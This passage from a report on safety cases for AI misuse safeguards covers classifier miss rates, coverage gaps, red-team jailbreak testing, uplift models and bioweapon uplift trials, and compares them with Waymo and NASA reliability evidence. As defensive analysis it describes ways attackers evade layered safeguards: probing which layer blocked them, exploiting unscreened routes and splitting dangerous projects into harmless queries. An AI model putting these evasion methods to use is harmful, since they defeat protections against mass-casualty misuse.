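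A developer does not have to assume anything about ρ. The joint miss rate always equals the first layer's miss rate times the share of its misses that the second layer also misses. The developer can measure that share by collecting harmful requests that get past the first layer and running them through the second. In Sharma and colleagues' test, adding the output classifier cut the attackers' success rate from 2% to 0.5%, so the classifier missed about a quarter of what had got past the other safeguards. That quarter is the right number to multiply by, even if the classifier would have had a different miss rate on a separate test set.

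Even this holds only for the attacks in the sample. Attackers adapt to the whole system, and earlier layers can change what later layers receive. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven safeguards combined into one system. In every comparison precise enough to show a difference, more attacks got through than they had estimated from testing each safeguard alone. The system also wrongly refused 83% of harmless requests, compared with their estimate of 60%.

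Attackers can also learn about the layers one at a time. Suppose one attempt in 1,000 gets past each of two layers. An attacker who has to beat both by luck needs about a million attempts. If the attacker can tell which layer stopped an attempt, and can reuse what worked against the first while looking for a way past the second, about 2,000 may be enough, because the attempts needed for each layer are added instead of multiplied. The developer can make this harder by giving the same response whichever layer blocks a request.

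### Requests that never reach the classifier

All of this assumes that the classifiers run. Coverage, c, is the share of relevant traffic on which a safeguard actually runs, and here the relevant traffic is harmful requests. If the classifier misses a share m of the harmful requests it screens, it stops none of the remaining 1 − c, and the effective miss rate is

(1 − c) + c × m.

With 98% coverage and a miss rate of 0.5%, the overall failure rate is about 2.5%. Four-fifths of the failures are requests the classifier never ran on. Halving the classifier's miss rate would reduce the overall rate to 2.2%, and even a perfect classifier would leave it at 2%. Halving the coverage gap to 1% would reduce it to 1.5%.

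In this formula, c is the share of harmful requests that the classifier screens. A developer could easily use the share of all requests by mistake, because that is simple to count. The two shares are equal only if harmful requests are as common in the gap as elsewhere. If attackers discover a gap that carries only one request in 1,000 and send a fifth of their requests through it, the effective miss rate rises above 20%.

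Gaps usually come from reasonable decisions. Developers exempt some customers whose legitimate work the classifiers would obstruct, and Anthropic's plan for its stricter safeguards allows some users to have models whose output the classifiers do not restrict. Staff and outside testers often need models with fewer protections. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than the company intended. Gaps can also appear when a team launches a voice service or coding tool without connecting it to the classifier, or when an existing product starts to accept a kind of file that the classifier cannot read.

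Changed settings are harder to notice because the classifier may appear to be running normally. In Yang's study, one judge was supposed to be a particular version of a language model, but a different version answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of them, the only sign of the switch was a field Yang recorded with each response. A test of the intended version provides no direct evidence about those batches. Lee and colleagues see this as a general problem for AI safety cases, since many applications rely on models that another company maintains and can update without notice.

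Several layers can also share the same gap. Suppose two classifiers each check 98% of harmful requests and miss 0.5% of those they check, with independent errors. If the gaps in their coverage are unrelated, about 0.06% of harmful requests get past both. If a single setting switches both off for the same 2% of requests, just over 2% get past both, and the second classifier adds little. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that a flag meant for internal use turned off both blocking and logging for Anthropic's contractors for eleven months.

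Still, coverage is much easier to measure than a miss rate. The developer can compare the number of answers leaving each service with the number of classifier verdicts and investigate any difference. It can also send known harmful requests through every route and see whether the classifier flags them. The counting only works for services that somebody remembered to include, and it would not have revealed a gap that also turned off the logs.

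### Can a part be safe on its own?

The developer could in principle fix all the problems so far by measuring the right quantities. A deeper objection is that safety belongs to a whole system in its setting, so no set of claims about parts can establish it. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment with Knight, later became one of the best-known engineers to hold this view. She argues that accidents can result from interactions between parts that all work as specified. Knight and Leveson had already noted in their paper that many faults in large systems lie in the connections between components, and that an experiment with one small program could not reveal anything about those faults.

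This kind of accident could easily happen in the running example. Suppose the output classifier checks each complete answer before the user receives it. To make the chatbot feel faster, the product team starts displaying answers word by word as the chatbot writes them. The classifier is as accurate as before, and every component would still pass its test, but the user has already read an answer by the time the classifier flags it.

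Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, apply the idea to AI misuse. A phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link, may look like any other message about an urgent deadline. The harm is in the linked page, which the model writing the email has no access to, so the model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write any emails. Similarly, most questions someone would ask while making a biological weapon would be about general laboratory work. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, such as the scanners that email services already use. They also expect reviewing an account's whole history to work better than judging a single query.

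The same argument applies to a classifier around the model if the classifier judges one conversation at a time. A user could divide a dangerous project into steps, ask a harmless question about each, and combine the answers. The classifier would be right to pass every question, so its miss rate would be zero. Something similar happened in the Trajectory Labs exercise, where four sessions ended in a working exploit although Anthropic's policy allowed each request. The developer's system claim has the same weakness. It counts usable answers to 50 listed questions, so it could remain true even if a user got a great deal of help from 200 questions not on the list.

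The objection goes too far if it means that claims about parts are worthless. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves make exceptions for content that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. Cullen (2024) replies in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system, and that deciding which takes judgment. Inability arguments also count against the strongest form of the objection, because a model that knows nothing useful about weapons can do less harm in every product that uses it. But even an inability claim depends partly on the setting, because search tools or further training may let the model do things it could not do in the test.

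### Contracts between the parts and the whole

Engineers want to be able to reuse claims about parts. A chip maker, for example, may sell the same chip to a dozen car companies, none of which wants to repeat the entire safety analysis. The usual solution is a contract in which the supplier guarantees that the part will behave in a certain way if certain assumptions hold. Whoever builds the system must then show that the assumptions hold there, which engineers call discharging them. If an assumption is false, the guarantee does not apply, and the supplier's test results do not support the system builder's claim.

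Modular safety cases apply this idea to the whole argument. Each module contains the argument that one part is safe, the claims that other modules may rely on, and the assumptions behind those claims. In Goal Structuring Notation, a symbol called an "away goal" marks a claim whose support is in another module. The approach suits modern aircraft, in which several programs share one computer. If engineers replace one program and the new version satisfies the old contract, they can keep most of the safety case for the others.

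ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, has a similar provision for a "safety element out of context". This is a part, such as a microcontroller, that a supplier develops without knowing which vehicle it will go into. The supplier writes down its assumptions about what the vehicle will require of the part and what conditions the vehicle will provide. The car company later compares these assumptions with the actual vehicle. If they don't match, somebody has to change the part or the vehicle, or show that the difference is harmless.

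In the University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), engineers first decide what the whole system needs from its machine-learning component, much as the hazard of a missed fire determined the 95% target for the wildfire satellite. They turn these needs into testable requirements, then build an argument covering the training data, the training, the verification of the model and its integration into the system. A developer following this method would set its classifier's target miss rate according to what the system needed, rather than deciding afterwards whether the rate the classifier achieved was good enough.

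Feakins and colleagues are wary of dividing up safety cases for AI. They criticise a proposal to give pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, its own safety case, because decisions at one stage affect all the others. But they describe ordinary safety cases as containing both system-level and component-level analysis. A contract is compatible with their view as long as somebody is responsible for the whole and checks the assumptions.

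### A contract for the output classifier

The developer could write the guarantee for its output classifier like this, again with invented numbers:

> Version 4 of the output classifier misses fewer than 5% of the harmful answers that the chatbot gives to requests that have passed version 7 of the input classifier.

This wording accounts for correlation because it covers only the requests that the input classifier misses. The developer can multiply 5% by the input classifier's miss rate without assuming that the two safeguards are independent. A random sample of 60 answers to these requests, with no misses, would support the guarantee with 95% confidence. But the sample is hard to get, because version 7 of the input classifier missed none of the 3,000 requests in its own test. If its true miss rate is 0.1%, the developer would have to send about 60,000 harmful requests to find 60 that get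 past it. The developer could instead ask testers for successful attacks or temporarily loosen the input classifier, but neither would give a random sample of what gets past version 7 in the live service.

The guarantee also needs assumptions, and each one needs somebody to check it.

| Assumption | How the developer could discharge it |
|---|---|
| At least 99.9% of harmful answers go through the classifier, including answers to staff, contractors and exempted users | Compare the number of answers with the number of verdicts on every route, and send known harmful requests down each |
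| No part of an answer reaches the user before the verdict | Test every product before launch and after each change to how it displays answers |
| Both classifiers, their settings and the chatbot are the ones in the test | Record the versions with every verdict, and repeat the test after any change |
| Users cannot tell which safeguard blocked them | Give the same message in each case, and have testers try to tell the difference |
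| The harm is recognisable within one conversation | Review accounts across conversations, which covers only part of the problem |
| Attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers | Collect evidence from bounties and from real attacks, which cannot settle the matter |

Suppose that the input classifier misses 0.1% of harmful requests and that both classifiers have the same 0.1% gap in coverage. The effective miss rate for the pair is 0.1% + 99.9% × 0.1% × 5%, or about 0.105%. Without the gap, it would be 0.005%. So about 95% of the harmful requests that get through do so because the classifiers never ran, and improving either classifier would make almost no difference. (The calculation takes each bound as true. How confident the developer should be that they are all true at once is a separate question.)

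The first four assumptions concern the developer's own service, and contracts work well for these. The second assumption would have required the product team to consult someone before it started displaying answers word by word. An advocate of the system view could fairly say that most of the safety argument now consists of facts about the system. But the developer can check those facts one at a time, and it can still rely on its classifier tests for a new product if the assumptions hold there.

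The fifth assumption may be false even when it is written down. For harm that a user assembles from separate conversations, the developer needs another safeguard, such as a monitor that reads everything asked from an account. That monitor would need its own contract, with a guarantee about users instead of answers. The contract would have to include the assumption that people do not spread their questions over several accounts or several companies' chatbots. The developer can investigate whether people are using several accounts, but has little means of checking whether they are also using other companies' chatbots.

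The comparison with car parts doesn't hold for the sixth assumption. A car company can measure the temperatures and voltages that a chip will be exposed to, and can design the vehicle to keep them within limits. The developer can't control how skilled its chatbot's attackers are, and they may look for conditions that its contracts don't cover. So it also needs a red team to attack the complete service, with every safeguard running and through every route that a novice could use. If the testers get usable answers to more than 5 of the 50 questions while all six assumptions hold, then either one of the guarantees is false or the developer has left out an assumption.

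## How is a safeguard test turned into an estimate of harm?

Suppose the developer's red team attacks the complete service for two months, and its best tester gets usable answers to four of the 50 questions. The system claim holds up. But the board wants to know how much the chatbot raises the probability of an attack that kills at least 1,000 people. That depends on how many people would try to make a weapon, how long they would keep trying and how much the answers would help them. A red team cannot measure any of these.

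The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues gives the most explicit published method for turning a safeguard test into an estimate of harm. The developer first measures how much extra time an attacker needs because of the safeguards, then puts the result into an "uplift model" to estimate the harm. Uplift is how much access to the AI system increases someone's chance of causing harm.

### Measuring safeguards in hours

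Experts on the threat write harmful requests covering each stage of making the weapon, in roughly the proportions a real attacker would send. Testers try to get the chatbot to answer them. A grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, where 1 means as helpful as the answer from a version without safeguards. The scores give a curve for each tester that shows how many requests they had fulfilled after a given number of hours. The developer's system claim concerns one point on such a curve, at five answers after two months.

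The test differs from the live service in some ways that make the safeguards look weaker than they are. Testers can start with the easiest requests, whereas a novice needs answers in the order the project requires. Testers can also submit an answer for grading every five minutes without penalty, while a novice who acted on a wrong answer might lose weeks.

Account bans would leave testers less time to look for jailbreaks, so the developer lets them carry on, tells them when it would have banned them, and adds time to their score. A second red team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. If that takes two days, a tester who would have lost ten accounts has 20 days added. Experts then adjust the figure for illegal methods that the testers could not try, such as using a stolen identity, so even this part of the method, the closest to a direct measurement, includes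 some judgment.

Finally, the developer combines the testers' curves. It then has to extrapolate them because some attackers may persist for much longer than any tester.

### From hours to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues calculate the risk in a given situation as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt.

Here a is the number of attempts per year, and D is the expected damage from a successful attempt. p(t) is the chance that an attempt succeeds if someone spends time t on it, and f(t) is the distribution of how long people persist. The integral is the average chance of success over all attempts. Only attempts longer than two weeks count, on the assumption that nobody succeeds faster.

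The curve p(t) has three versions: one for a world without the chatbot, one for the chatbot without safeguards, and one for the guarded chatbot. The uplift is R with the guarded chatbot minus R without any chatbot. (The paper's printed equation for the risk without a chatbot contains the curve for the unguarded one. This must be a slip, because the text describes that risk as the one that exists without deployment, and with the printed curve the uplift could never be positive.)

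The red team's result determines the guarded curve. Suppose a novice has made s months of progress with free use of the chatbot, and that getting past the safeguards for the same requests would have taken another E months. Then

p_guarded(s + E) = p_unguarded(s).

So a novice who spends three months on the project, half of it on jailbreaks, has the same chance of success as someone who spends a month and a half using the model without safeguards.

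Clymer and colleagues assume that novices send the guarded chatbot every request they would have sent the unguarded one, however long each takes. Real novices would at some point give up and go back to a search engine. Because the equation ignores this, it can put a novice's chance of success below what it would be with no chatbot at all if the safeguards take long enough to beat. The chatbot then appears to prevent attacks by wasting attackers' time. That may happen occasionally, but a cautious developer would not want credit for it and could instead use the higher of the equation's estimate and the chance of success without a chatbot.

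### Twenty attempts a year

The following numbers are invented. Twenty people a year try to carry out the kind of attack the board is worried about. Most give up after a month, and a few keep going for a year.

| Length of attempt | Share of attempts | Chance of success without the chatbot | With the unguarded chatbot | With the guarded chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 70% | 0 | 0.1% | 0 |
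| 3 months | 25% | 0.1% | 1% | 0.3% |
| 12 months | 5% | 1% | 5% | 2.5% |
| **Expected successes per year** | | **0.015** | **0.114** | **0.040** |

With the guarded chatbot, the average chance of success per attempt is 25% × 0.3% + 5% × 2.5%, or 0.2%, so 20 attempts a year give 0.04 expected successes. Without the chatbot, there would be 0.015 expected successes a year. The uplift is therefore 0.025, or one extra successful attack every 40 years. The unguarded chatbot would add 0.099, so the safeguards remove about three-quarters of the uplift. If a successful attack kills 10,000 people on average, the guarded chatbot adds 250 expected deaths a year.

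Now suppose there are 80 attempts a year instead of 20. The uplift quadruples to 0.1, slightly more than the unguarded chatbot added with 20 attempts. The safeguard results haven't changed, and neither has the truth of any component or system claim. The board's decision could easily depend on whether there are 20 attempts or 80, and the developer cannot find that out by testing the chatbot.

A few persistent people also account for much of the uplift. Only one of the 20 attempts lasts a year, but it accounts for 60% of the uplift. Since testers seldom attack one set of safeguards for a year, the developer would have extrapolated the part of the curve that affects the estimate most.

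These numbers are far too high to support the developer's outcome claim that the chatbot adds less than one in ten million to the annual probability of such an attack. With 20 attempts a year, the chatbot could add no more than one in 200 million to the average attempt's chance of success. Showing this directly would take about 600 million attempts without a success, by the rule of three. The developer would instead have to argue that almost nobody tries, or that those who try would nearly always fail even with the chatbot's full help. Better tests of the safeguards would not support either argument.

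### Where the inputs come from

The model has seven inputs, and the safeguard test supplies one of them. The last column below gives the uplift in the example if only that row's input doubles. The starting uplift is 0.025.

| Input | Source | Uplift if it doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Measured by the red team, then adjusted and extrapolated | Lower, by an amount that depends on the curves |
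| Success curve with the unguarded chatbot | Experts, using capability tests | 0.065 |
| Requests a novice makes per day | Experts, using capability tests | Lower, because the same progress requires more jailbreaking |
| Success curve without the chatbot | Experts | 0.010 |
| Share of people who persist for a year | Experts | 0.040 |
| Attempts per year | Experts | 0.050 |
| Damage per successful attack | Experts | 0.025, with each attack twice as harmful |

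The safeguards matter a great deal in this model. With the other inputs fixed, the uplift is 0 if they are perfect and 0.099 if they are useless. The developer can narrow that range by testing, but it cannot learn from more testing how many people want to make a weapon. Two well-informed experts could easily disagree about that number by a factor of ten, and about the damage by more. These two inputs multiply the whole result, so errors in them will often outweigh any precision the red team has achieved.

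The guarded chatbot adds about a quarter as much risk as the unguarded one, however many people try and however deadly a successful attack is. Doubling the share of people who keep going for a year raises this figure only from 25% to 29%. The developer is therefore much better placed to claim that its safeguards remove most of the uplift than to say how much risk remains. It still needs the success curves for either claim.

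Clymer and colleagues also assume that attempts are independent, that a fixed number occur each year, and that a novice wants a fixed number of answers a day and wouldn't benefit much from more. They further assume that the chatbot affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes. This is doubtful, because a helpful chatbot might encourage people who would otherwise never have started. If the guarded chatbot raised the number of attempts from 20 to 30, the uplift would be 0.045 instead of 0.025, and the number of attempts would no longer cancel out of the comparison with the unguarded chatbot.

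### Conservative choices and a month to respond

Clymer and colleagues call the uplift model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. In their safety case, the evidence that the assumptions and parameters are conservative is "expert assessment". They still think an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. With a model, a critic can at least see which number to dispute, which is hard to do from a statement that the risk is low.

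The paper's main answer to the uncertainty is to make choices that are likely to overstate the risk. This works as long as the developer does not need to do it too often. If the developer multiplies four inputs together and sets each at three times its best guess, the estimate is 81 times what the best guesses would give. The paper warns that such evaluations could end up "crying wolf" and burden companies unnecessarily.

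For a claim about added risk, the cautious assumption is that attackers could do little without the developer's chatbot. A developer might instead assume, out of prudence, that they are already quite capable, but this raises the baseline and so lowers the estimated uplift, as the table shows.

The developer also keeps testing after release. Once many more people have access, someone may find a jailbreak that the testers missed, so the red team keeps looking for new ones, including on social media and black markets. If the developer cannot repair the safeguards within the month that the safety case allows, it can restrict access to the chatbot. To test whether a month is short enough, Clymer and colleagues simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the limit, because attackers need time to turn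 answers into a weapon.

That result depends on the kind of harm. A month would be far too long if somebody could do serious damage within days of finding a jailbreak, and Clymer and colleagues do not resolve such cases. They also say the argument is hard to make when a few answers are enough to cause great harm.

The month also starts only when the developer notices the problem. In the worked example, an unnoticed universal jailbreak would eventually raise the uplift from 0.025 to 0.099 a year. Developers can be slow to notice failures, as when Anthropic's filters and logs were off for its contractors for eleven months. The developer would need evidence about how quickly it detects failures, as well as a policy for responding to them.

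### Quizzes, plans and laboratory work

Doubling the success curve for the unguarded chatbot raised the uplift from 0.025 to 0.065, a larger increase than doubling any other input produced. The experts who estimate that curve rely on capability tests, which range from quizzes given to the model, to trials in which people write plans with its help, to trials in which people do the laboratory work.

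Models do very well on the quizzes. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports that, within a year, Claude went from worse than world-class experts to comfortably better on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories. But the test doesn't involve novices, so it doesn't show whether somebody with no training could ask the right question or use the answer correctly.

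Planning trials also involve novices. In a trial reported in the Claude Opus 4 system card, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Specialists from the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The internet group scored 25% on average and the group with Opus 4 scored 63%, 2.53 times as high. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

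The measured ratio of 2.53 is below the threshold of 2.8, but the trial was too small to show which side of the threshold the model was on. Anthropic gives each score as plus or minus 13 points. If that is the standard deviation among nine people, a 95% interval for the ratio runs from about 1.8 to 3.6. Anthropic said the result was close enough to the threshold that the company could not rule out the need for stricter safeguards.

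No model could have reached the upper threshold, a ratio of 5, because the internet group scored 25% and a perfect score is only four times that. A developer that sets a threshold as a ratio needs to know roughly how well the control group will do.

The more basic difficulty is that 63% is a score for a written plan. All the participants' plans contained critical failures, any of which might have stopped a real project. Two plans that would certainly fail can get very different scores, even though the success curve in the uplift model would be at zero for both. Anthropic itself calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real attempts, which also require materials, practical skill and persistence.

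*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger planning trial, run for Amazon with 527 non-experts and covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Some participants had the internet, some had a pre-release Amazon model, and some wrote a plan without the model and then revised it with the model's help. Experts who did not know which group each plan came from judged its chance of success. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale, for both new and revised plans.

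Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards and further training, and the model no longer met it in a retest. Yet experts rated the model's instructions at least as good as a specialist's in 19% to 69% of cases, depending on the kind of weapon. So a model could give expert-level biology instructions without making novices' biological plans materially better by this measure.

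Asking experts for a plan's chance of success instead of a mark brings the result closer to what the uplift model needs, but it would be a mistake to use those chances directly. By the study's most sceptical average, experts gave the biological plans written with the AI model a 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. With 20 attempts a year, that would mean a mass-casualty attack about every two years. But the researchers had specified the agent and the target, and the participants never had to obtain or make anything. Gupta and colleagues also stress that the experts' judgments are projections, because nobody can ethically test such plans by carrying them out.

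### What happened in the laboratory

Researchers can at least test the practical skills on harmless material. Anthropic tried this in 2024 by having eight people carry out basic laboratory procedures. The group with Claude did no better than the group with only the internet. But both did surprisingly well, which suggested that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many people had thought.

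In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran a far larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They had 153 novices work alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The tasks used a harmless virus and resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 novices to use only the internet and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

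Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five without it (6.6%). This is no evidence of uplift and only weak evidence against it, because with so few successes the 95% interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues calculate that their trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

Other results suggest AI helped somewhat. About 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the results and estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. This is the best public estimate of how mid-2025 models affect laboratory work, but the range includes both a modest hindrance and a substantial benefit.

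A model can do very well on a quiz and improve a plan considerably but still make little difference in a laboratory, for several reasons. Specialists write the quizzes in technical language and can recognise a wrong answer, which novices often cannot. In the trial, the models frequently gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, so the AI group ordered materials sooner but was no more likely to order the right ones. Some skills are also easier to learn by watching than by reading, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. In addition, 40% of the AI group never uploaded a picture of their work to ask what had gone wrong.

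A novice has to get every step of a project right to complete it, so the chances of success at each step multiply. Suppose a project has ten steps, and a novice has a 60% chance of getting each one right. The chance of completing all ten is 0.6%. If AI raises the chance at each step to 70%, the chance of completing the project rises to 2.8%. The average step has improved by a sixth, but success is almost five times as likely. Suppose instead that AI makes nine steps certain and leaves the novice unable to do the tenth. The average score is 90%, but the project always fails. So even if the score for each step is accurate, the average might greatly understate or overstate the uplift, depending on where the remaining obstacles are.

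The laboratory trial also leaves out some obstacles. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, and they did not have to combine the steps into a single project. But they had only eight weeks, four hours of training in using AI, and models that are now well over a year old. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

This last limitation is hard to avoid. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* places biological risk in a "zone of ambiguity". The company's models pass most of the quick tests, so the results no longer support a strong argument that the risk is low, but they don't show that the risk is high either. Laboratory trials would be better evidence, but they take so long that more powerful models are available before the trials finish.

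### Asking experts for the missing numbers

No experiment measures the number of attempts or the damage, so somebody has to estimate them. Nuclear safety engineers have long done this by expert elicitation, in which specialists give numerical estimates under a procedure meant to reduce bias and overconfidence. Since 2025, researchers have used the same approach to build quantitative risk models for AI.

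*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine such models for different kinds of cyberattack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. Each model multiplies the number of attackers by the attempts each attacker makes per year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The formula is almost the same as in Clymer and colleagues' uplift model, except that AI can change any of the four factors. In these models, attackers have unrestricted access to the AI, so the results correspond to the unguarded chatbot in the running example.

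Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks, one of hacking puzzles and one of real software vulnerabilities, to connect AI to the four factors. For a model of ransomware attacks on small companies, nine security experts estimated what each factor would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a benchmark task of a given difficulty. They gave a best guess and a range, discussed their answers, and estimated again. A computer drew thousands of values from the experts' ranges to produce a distribution of annual losses. This one scenario required about 50 estimates from each expert, so Murray and colleagues had a language model play five different experts for the other eight.

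The human experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. This may be partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, while the other quantities have no upper limit. Disagreement about those quantities also grew as the benchmark task became harder. This matches the uplift model, where tests provide the least evidence about the inputs that multiply everything else.

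The simulated experts' estimates of the chances of success were within 6% of the humans' on average, but their estimates of the other quantities were up to 70% lower. The estimated increase in total risk could differ more than tenfold between the two groups. A developer could therefore get a very different answer from the same benchmark scores by asking simulated experts instead of human ones.

Some results also came from how the estimators expressed their uncertainty. In two scenarios, AI at its late-2025 level appeared to reduce the expected losses. The simulated experts explained that the tools might mislead skilled attackers or get in their way. But they also gave narrower ranges than the baseline figures had, leaving out some of the rare and very large losses, and this lowered the average. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions, and publish them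 so that experts can pinpoint where they disagree.

*Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI reached several capabilities, such as matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory problem-solving test. The increase of 1.2 percentage points is 120,000 times the limit in the example developer's outcome claim. Because the survey covers AI in general, an expert could accept both the forecast and the claim, but only by believing that the developer's one guarded chatbot contributes almost nothing to the total.

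Hong and colleagues' trial was a rare check on this kind of judgment. Before the results were known, experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) expected 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. They had expected AI to more than double the success rate, and they overestimated the AI group's rate by a factor of five. They were predicting performance on a defined set of tasks over eight weeks, with models they could try for themselves. Estimates of how many people will attempt an attack are unlikely to be more accurate, and nobody can check them in a laboratory.

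The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that superforecasters made better predictions than specialists in biosecurity and virology. After seeing the results, most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large outbreak in 2028, and their estimates moved closer together.

The institute also asked the forecasters what it would mean if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as likely to succeed. They associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In the uplift model, multiplying everyone's chance of success by five would multiply the risk by five. The two estimates are compatible if most of the risk comes from other sources, such as people who already have the skills. For example, if novices held back by laboratory work account for a quarter of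 the risk, making them five times as likely to succeed would double the total.

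## Can harm in deployment be measured directly?

The uplift model needs figures for attempts and damage that no test can supply. A developer could instead release the chatbot and count the harm that follows, which could support an outcome claim without any claims about components. If driverless cars injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, a regulator can accept that they are safer without knowing how often their software mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian. Driverless cars have now driven enough miles to support some claims of this kind, but the method quickly becomes impractical as the harm gets rarer.

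### How many miles without a death?

Crashes on American roads killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their fatality rate is no higher.

This is the calculation behind the rule of three, with miles in place of test items. To claim with 95% confidence that the death rate is no higher than F per mile, the cars have to drive n miles without a death, where (1 − F)^n = 0.05. If F is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to drive that far.

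Driving 275 million miles would be enough only if nobody died. After one death, the cars would need about 435 million miles to support the same claim. Even cars that killed people at a tenth of the human rate would have about a one in four chance of failing the original test by causing a death. Showing that the cars are better than human drivers would take far longer. Kalra and Paddock calculate that cars 20% safer than human drivers would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing this, which would take the same fleet about 500 years.

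Measuring more common harms takes much less driving. Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that the injury rate is no higher than that of human drivers.

Kalra and Paddock conclude that test driving alone cannot establish the safety of driverless cars before their release. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) adds that it may be impossible to gauge their safety accurately until a great many are on the road, which would mean the public has to accept the risk before anyone can measure it.

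### What Waymo's record supports

When Kalra and Paddock did their calculation, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. By June 2026, Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. This is close to RAND's 275 million, but it does not settle the question about deaths, because RAND's figure applies only if there are none and its benchmark includes every kind of American road. Waymo considers its mileage too small for a statistical comparison of fatal crashes and does not report those crashes separately.

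The record does strongly support a claim about injuries. Waymo's cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. This is a reduction of 82%, or 841 fewer injury crashes over the whole distance. Crashes that caused a serious injury or a death fell by 95%, to about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58.

The comparison depends on assumptions about how many crashes by human drivers go unreported. Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main conclusion would still hold.

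The roads matter more, because the comparison covers only surface streets in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area, none of which gets much snow. It leaves out freeways because Waymo has driven too little on them to compare. Waymo adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, but not for the time of day. Its benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the result does not show that the cars are 82% safer than a sober, attentive driver.

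We also can't assume the same percentage applies in another city. Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco and 71% fewer in Phoenix, but its cars had slightly more injury crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix. The reduction was larger in San Francisco because human drivers' injury crash rate was more than three times as high there.

Waymo's figures also combine many versions of its software, and the next version has no record. The company therefore uses a set of tests and a safety case to decide, before release, whether a version is safe enough, and uses crash statistics only to check whether that process is working. Even after hundreds of millions of miles, Waymo still needs an argument that the new version will behave at least as well as the old ones.

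This evidence is unusually good. Waymo knows how far its cars have driven, and American regulators require it to report every crash that injures somebody. Waymo's cars can also be compared with millions of human drivers, and other road users generally aren't looking for ways to make them crash. The developer in the running example has none of these advantages for biological attacks.

### Failures too rare to wait for

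Engineers met the same difficulty long before driverless cars. Butler and Finelli, the NASA researchers who objected to assuming that programs fail independently, also calculated how long it would take to test flight software directly. Their example in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) is a system that must have no more than one chance in a billion of failing during a ten-hour flight. At that limit, the system would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so a tester with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see a failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

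One possible way to shorten testing is to extrapolate. A program fails less often as programmers find and fix its bugs, and "reliability growth models" project this trend into the future. Butler and Finelli fitted one of these models to data from six programs. For one program, the projected failure rate reached the required level once programmers had removed 23 bugs, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years of running the program. It would take this long because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up early, and those that remain rarely cause a failure.

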